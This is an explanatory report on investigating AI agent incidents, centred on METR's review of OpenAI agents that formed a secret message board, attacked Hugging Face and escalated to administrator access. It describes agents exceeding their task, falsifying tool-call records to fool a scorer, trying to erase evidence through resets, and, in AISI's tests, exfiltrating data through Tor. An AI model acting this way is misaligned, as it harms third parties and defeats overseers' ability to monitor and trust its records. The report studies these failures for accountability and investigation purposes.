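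Scale creates a second difficulty. The Qantas flaw caused one accident in 28 million flight hours. If AI agents failed once in 28 million tasks and carried out 100 million tasks a day, they would fail three or four times daily. The ATSB took more than three years to investigate one flight. Investigators of AI failures would have to study only a few serious or puzzling cases individually and use statistics for the rest. They would have more failures to compare than the ATSB, which had only three known failures of the faulty unit.

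No treaty gives AI investigators the access that the Chicago Convention gives air accident investigators. Suppose an agent built in the United States and operated by an Indian company harms a customer in Germany. Germany could investigate under its own law, but it would have no recognised right to the developer's records, and the American and Indian authorities would have no duty to help.

### Proposals for an AI investigator

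The American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board in 2016. More recent work has focused on the records such a board would need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and the companies deploying agents provide these records on request. Kühlewind and Birkholz's 2026 draft standard would make some of them harder to falsify, but neither proposal would give an investigator the power to demand them.

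Two American states require AI developers to report safety incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, gives them 72 hours. Officials will learn from these reports that something happened, but neither law creates an equivalent of the NTSB to take the logs and find out why.

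The United States has tried to copy the aviation model for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, brought together officials and industry experts to study major breaches. Critics objected that it could not compel companies to provide evidence and that some members worked for firms with an interest in its findings. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. An AI board would be just as easy to stop unless it had its own legal powers and members whom a department could not dismiss at will.

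Opponents of a dedicated body also argue that AI has no clear equivalent of an accident. Aviation investigators examine deaths, serious injuries and major damage to aircraft, while many AI harms are small, spread over many people or hard to trace to one system. This is a good reason to begin with a short list of events that trigger an investigation, such as a death, a large financial loss or an agent breaking out of a test environment, and leave discrimination or misinformation to other regulators.

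Developers also worry that published findings could reveal trade secrets or teach attackers how to repeat an incident. An investigator can withhold the technical details until the developer has fixed the fault. The ATSB published Airbus's filter logic in enough detail for outsiders to follow the error, with no evident harm to Airbus. But some AI flaws have no complete fix, and the investigator may then have to share the details only with other developers and publish a shorter account.

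## Investigating AI agents that used an unauthorised channel

No accident board has a legal right to an AI company's records, so when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, outsiders could investigate only because OpenAI let them. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings, their methods and the limitations of those methods.

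### What the agents did

In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to attack a piece of practice software through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared some internal infrastructure. On 8 July, one agent used it to leave a message asking for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

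Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the codes without attacking anything. They did not submit them because they expected a scorer to read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI did not run this check, so the agents could have submitted the codes and passed. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the imagined scorer. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

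In their written reasoning, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One went ahead anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". In its search, METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

### A channel that some staff had already seen

The agents' messages were mostly text in clipped English, and the investigators could decode about three-quarters of the files they identified. An auditor with a copy of the board could have read much of it, which isn't true of latent messages. The first failure was that the incident responders did not know the messages existed.

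Other OpenAI staff did know the agents were communicating. According to OpenAI's report, agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and an internal team noticed around the end of that month. On 27 June, security staff following up a different alert traced it to agents using a message board, but the on-call team advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic caused the shared infrastructure to fail. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

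OpenAI says that its incident leaders were still unaware of the board or its significance at the time of the rebuild. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several signs the company missed or failed to act on. An auditor who asks only whether anyone has noticed an undeclared channel could therefore get a truthful "yes" even if nobody acted on the discovery. The report has to reach someone with the authority to stop the agents.

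OpenAI's monitoring finally raised an alarm on 19 July about activity on the company's own systems. OpenAI connected this activity to Hugging Face the next day, when the two firms compared their investigations and found the same stolen credentials in both. Neither firm had found the connection from its own records alone.

### The terms of access

OpenAI chose the period the investigators could cover, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed seven questions with them. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, or the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The investigators interviewed nine researchers and could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

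METR took no payment, but it used free access to OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of these terms. In return, METR could state whether OpenAI had made any important removals that were not disclosed in the report, and METR states that it had not.

Commenters under *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* on the forum LessWrong objected to the report's narrow scope. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since METR's access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. METR concedes that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

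The objection applies more to what the report omits than to what it contains. The report discloses that agents falsified records and that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts was badly incomplete, though OpenAI had little reason to want readers to learn either fact.

### Matching messages to their authors

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. To check how much these covered, the investigators picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for each author's transcript. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the investigators found the authors of only three.

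Three out of 15 is compatible with a true share of between 4 and 48 per cent. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages on the attack and estimated the share at roughly 30 per cent. A selection meant to capture the attack had missed most of it. OpenAI then ran a much simpler search for any agent in the test whose transcript mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. Auditors should ask for records selected by a simple rule like this one, because such a rule is easier to check than a company's judgement of what is relevant.

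Tracing a message to its author let the investigators see why the agent wrote it, which agents read it and what they did next. The board showed only the name each author had chosen. Agents could use one another's names, and on 13 July one admitted to impersonating another by accident. Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. METR used the larger set of transcripts to confirm that a name usually belonged to a single agent.

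### Rebuilding the timeline

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. However, agents often saw the real time while working, for example when they asked a computer for the date. The investigators used these moments as fixed points and spaced the steps between them evenly. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, the investigators would place step 220 at 10:10.

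The method was tested by hiding known times and estimating each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8 per cent of estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. Known times tend to cluster, so the test provides little evidence of how accurate the method is over long stretches without one.

OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions. Ten were fixed points, accurate to within seconds, and ten were estimates, accurate to within a few minutes. Ten estimates are too few to show how common larger errors are.

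The timeline is therefore reliable enough to show that the board came before the attack, but not always to show which of two agents had an idea first. METR found three agents that seemed to have falsified a record shortly before the agent that announced the technique to the others did, and it notes that inaccurate times might explain this.

### Falsified entries in the transcripts

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain falsified tool calls. These entries may show a command that never ran or a result that the agent made up.

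All the cases METR found were small experiments that were easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed one word appeared to print another. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found little sign that they were also trying to deceive people. The agents discussed the experiments openly on the board and in their reasoning, which helped the investigators recognise the false entries.

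An agent that did not reveal its aims would be harder to catch. METR's automated search missed several falsified entries that the investigators found by other means, so the true share of affected transcripts is probably above 7 per cent. METR doubts that it missed any large-scale falsification, because it would expect to have seen attempts between crude tests and perfect concealment. That argument is reasonable for agents that shared each improvement with the group, but it would be weaker for an agent working alone.

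The 7 per cent refers to transcripts, not individual entries. If each transcript contained 2,000 tool calls and each affected transcript had five false entries, fewer than one entry in 5,000 would be false. An auditor would be wrong to discard the transcripts because of the 7 per cent figure. But an agent with something to hide would falsify the entries that matter most, so a low average error rate gives little assurance when a conclusion depends on one entry.

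A tamper-evident log does not expose entries that were false from the start, so the auditor needs a second record, kept somewhere the agent cannot reach. Hugging Face had such a record. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the company's own analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. An auditor could check the agents' transcripts against those actions, at least for the part of the attack that reached Hugging Face.

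METR says that agents altered the transcripts it received from OpenAI, but OpenAI's report says that no attempt OpenAI observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors receive. These claims appear to conflict, though both could be true if OpenAI's monitors receive a different log. Neither report says that they do, and METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication. METR gives specific examples, so its account deserves more weight for the transcripts it examined. OpenAI could settle the question by comparing one of the 96 transcripts with the log that its monitors receive.

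Transcripts also had gaps because agents' computers sometimes reset to an earlier state. This erased recent activity from the transcript and from the agent's own memory, but not from the board. One agent noticed messages from itself that it did not remember sending. METR estimates that resets removed 3 to 4 per cent of the agents' activity after they found the board. Some agents tried to trigger a reset to erase evidence, but METR saw no sign that they succeeded.

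The copy of the board also has a weakness, because OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held the board. METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but it had no transcripts from that last day.

### Estimating what was missing

The investigators repeated their sampling test on the larger set of transcripts. They drew another 100 random messages from the board and found the exact action that posted each of 93. They linked six more to an agent but not to a specific action, and could not find the author of the last one. METR concludes that its transcripts include the agents behind "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and contain a little over 90% of the activity itself.

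A sample of 100 leaves more room for error than these figures suggest. Even if the investigators had found the author of every sampled message, about 3 per cent of all messages could still have come from agents missing from the transcripts, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. If 3 per cent did, a sample of 100 would have about a 5 per cent chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of including none of them.

With one author missing, that limit rises to 4.7 per cent, so the sample narrowly supports "over 95 per cent". Seven messages lacked an exact action, so the overall share of messages without one is plausibly about 3 to 14 per cent.

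Even a small share of missing messages can matter. Three per cent of the roughly 63,000 messages that were not files is about 1,900, and a single post containing working Hugging Face credentials helped to start the attack. A random sample works well for estimating how many messages are missing, but poorly for ruling out that an important one is among them.

The sample also came entirely from the main board, so it gives no information about other channels. The search for transcripts had the same limitation because it selected agents that mentioned that board. An agent that communicated only through other channels could be absent from both datasets.

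Agents also used channels other than the main board. They had opened a different board about five hours earlier, and some exchanged files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised communication on the shared infrastructure. METR found this plausible but did not check it carefully, and the estimate cannot include channels that OpenAI has not found. One of METR's searches looked for agents communicating elsewhere but missed a method that the investigators found only when they searched for attempts to delete messages.

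Comparing two searches can give a rough idea of how much both have missed. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count wild animals. Suppose one team looks through network records and finds 60 unauthorised channels. A second team reads transcripts and finds 50, including 30 that the first team also found. The second team found half of the first team's 60, so it probably finds about half of all channels. If its 50 are half of the total, there are about 100:

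total ≈ (60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the teams found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 channels, which leaves about 20 undiscovered. The true total could be from about 85 to 115 because of chance alone.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, so that a channel found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If both teams mostly find busy channels, their findings will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low. If each team searches for channels that the other cannot detect, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. With only ten channels in common, for example, the formula would give 300.

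Channels that neither team could detect do not affect the estimate. If there were another 100 of these, the teams would still find 60 and 50, with 30 in common, and would still estimate a total of 100. The method works best when the searches use different kinds of evidence. Two searches of the same transcripts by the same AI model would probably miss many of the same channels.

### Using AI to investigate AI

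Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens. If they averaged three million, one person reading 250 words a minute full-time would need almost 100 years to finish them. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack also ran.

These AI analysts made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also produced more than a thousand pages of reports, which were often hard to follow and buried the most important findings. A researcher jokingly called the process a "slop-vestigation", according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*.

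METR also found that the analysts tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. One analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first analyst might have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the board had approved the submission.

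METR did not catch an AI analyst lying but is not confident that it would have. LessWrong commenters argued that the method would fail completely if the analysts were working with the agents under investigation. An investigator can reduce this risk by giving the same transcripts to a model from another developer and having people examine the disagreements. Planting known cases in the transcripts would show how many the analysts miss. Neither step would be perfect, since models from different companies can make similar mistakes, but without AI, investigators would have left nearly all of the evidence unread.

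Some findings depend more on the analysts' judgement than others. When an analyst claims to have found the action that posted a message, a person can check that point in the transcript. A claim about why an agent acted is much harder to verify.

METR and OpenAI also differ on the agents' motives. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR had an analyst classify 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and judged that about 60 per cent were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30 per cent were mainly seeking solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, but its conclusion is still more convincing because the agents already had a method for calculating the codes and so had less need to steal them.

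### How the other investigations compare

OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and METR's is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's report still covers more of the history, including the warning signs in May and June and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The UK AI Security Institute investigated a separate incident and described it in its *Incident Report*.

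| | METR | OpenAI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | Outsiders, on OpenAI's terms | The company, with outside advisers | The institute, with a METR review planned |
| First sign of trouble | Not covered | Alert about activity on internal systems | Alert about data leaving a test system |
| Main evidence | About 1,300 transcripts and the message board | Company systems, and millions of training and test runs | 122 test runs |

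OpenAI could also examine how its models learned this behaviour. In one training run that contributed to the main model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the behaviour developed from training with an official collaboration tool. That is plausible, but the trend alone does not show which part of the training caused it.

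OpenAI also says its current monitoring of agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company already knew what to look for when it made this assessment, and it does not say how many false alarms the monitor produces. A fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had never seen.

AISI's incident was small enough for experts to review in detail alongside automated searches. On 28 July, its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped the tests within an hour. It then found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, including an attempt to insert malicious code into a public software project.

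AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access but did not expect them to use it this way. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The affected runs were therefore not independent. Nine of the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5 (21 per cent) involved unauthorised actions, but this share is not a reliable estimate of the chance that a fresh run would involve such actions.

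### What a root-cause investigation would need

Before its investigation began, METR published a proposal calling for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the most serious incidents. These researchers would establish what motivated the agents and how training produced those motives. The Decoder lists the access they would need, most of which METR did not get from OpenAI.

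| Access | What it could reveal | What METR had |
|---|---|---|
| The models involved | Whether the behaviour recurs when conditions change | Not the main model |
| Complete transcripts | What the agents did and why | Most of those from the main board |
| Staff interviews | How staff collected the data and what they knew | Nine researchers |
| Searches of training data | How often similar behaviour occurred in training | None |
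| Retraining without selected data | Whether those data caused the behaviour | None |

METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests first publishing basic facts from a narrower one. Retraining a large model would be expensive, and developers would be reluctant to show outsiders their training data. Rerunning the existing model would cost far less and answer some of the most useful questions.

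Agents on the board mostly discussed impossible tasks, which suggests that these tasks drove them to look for help. But in AISI's tests, some agents took unauthorised actions even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge as intended. Investigators could separate the possible causes by giving the same model matched solvable and impossible tasks, each with and without messages from other agents. They would have to do this in a sealed environment with fake targets. OpenAI has kept the main model in restricted storage, so the experiment is still possible if the company allows it.
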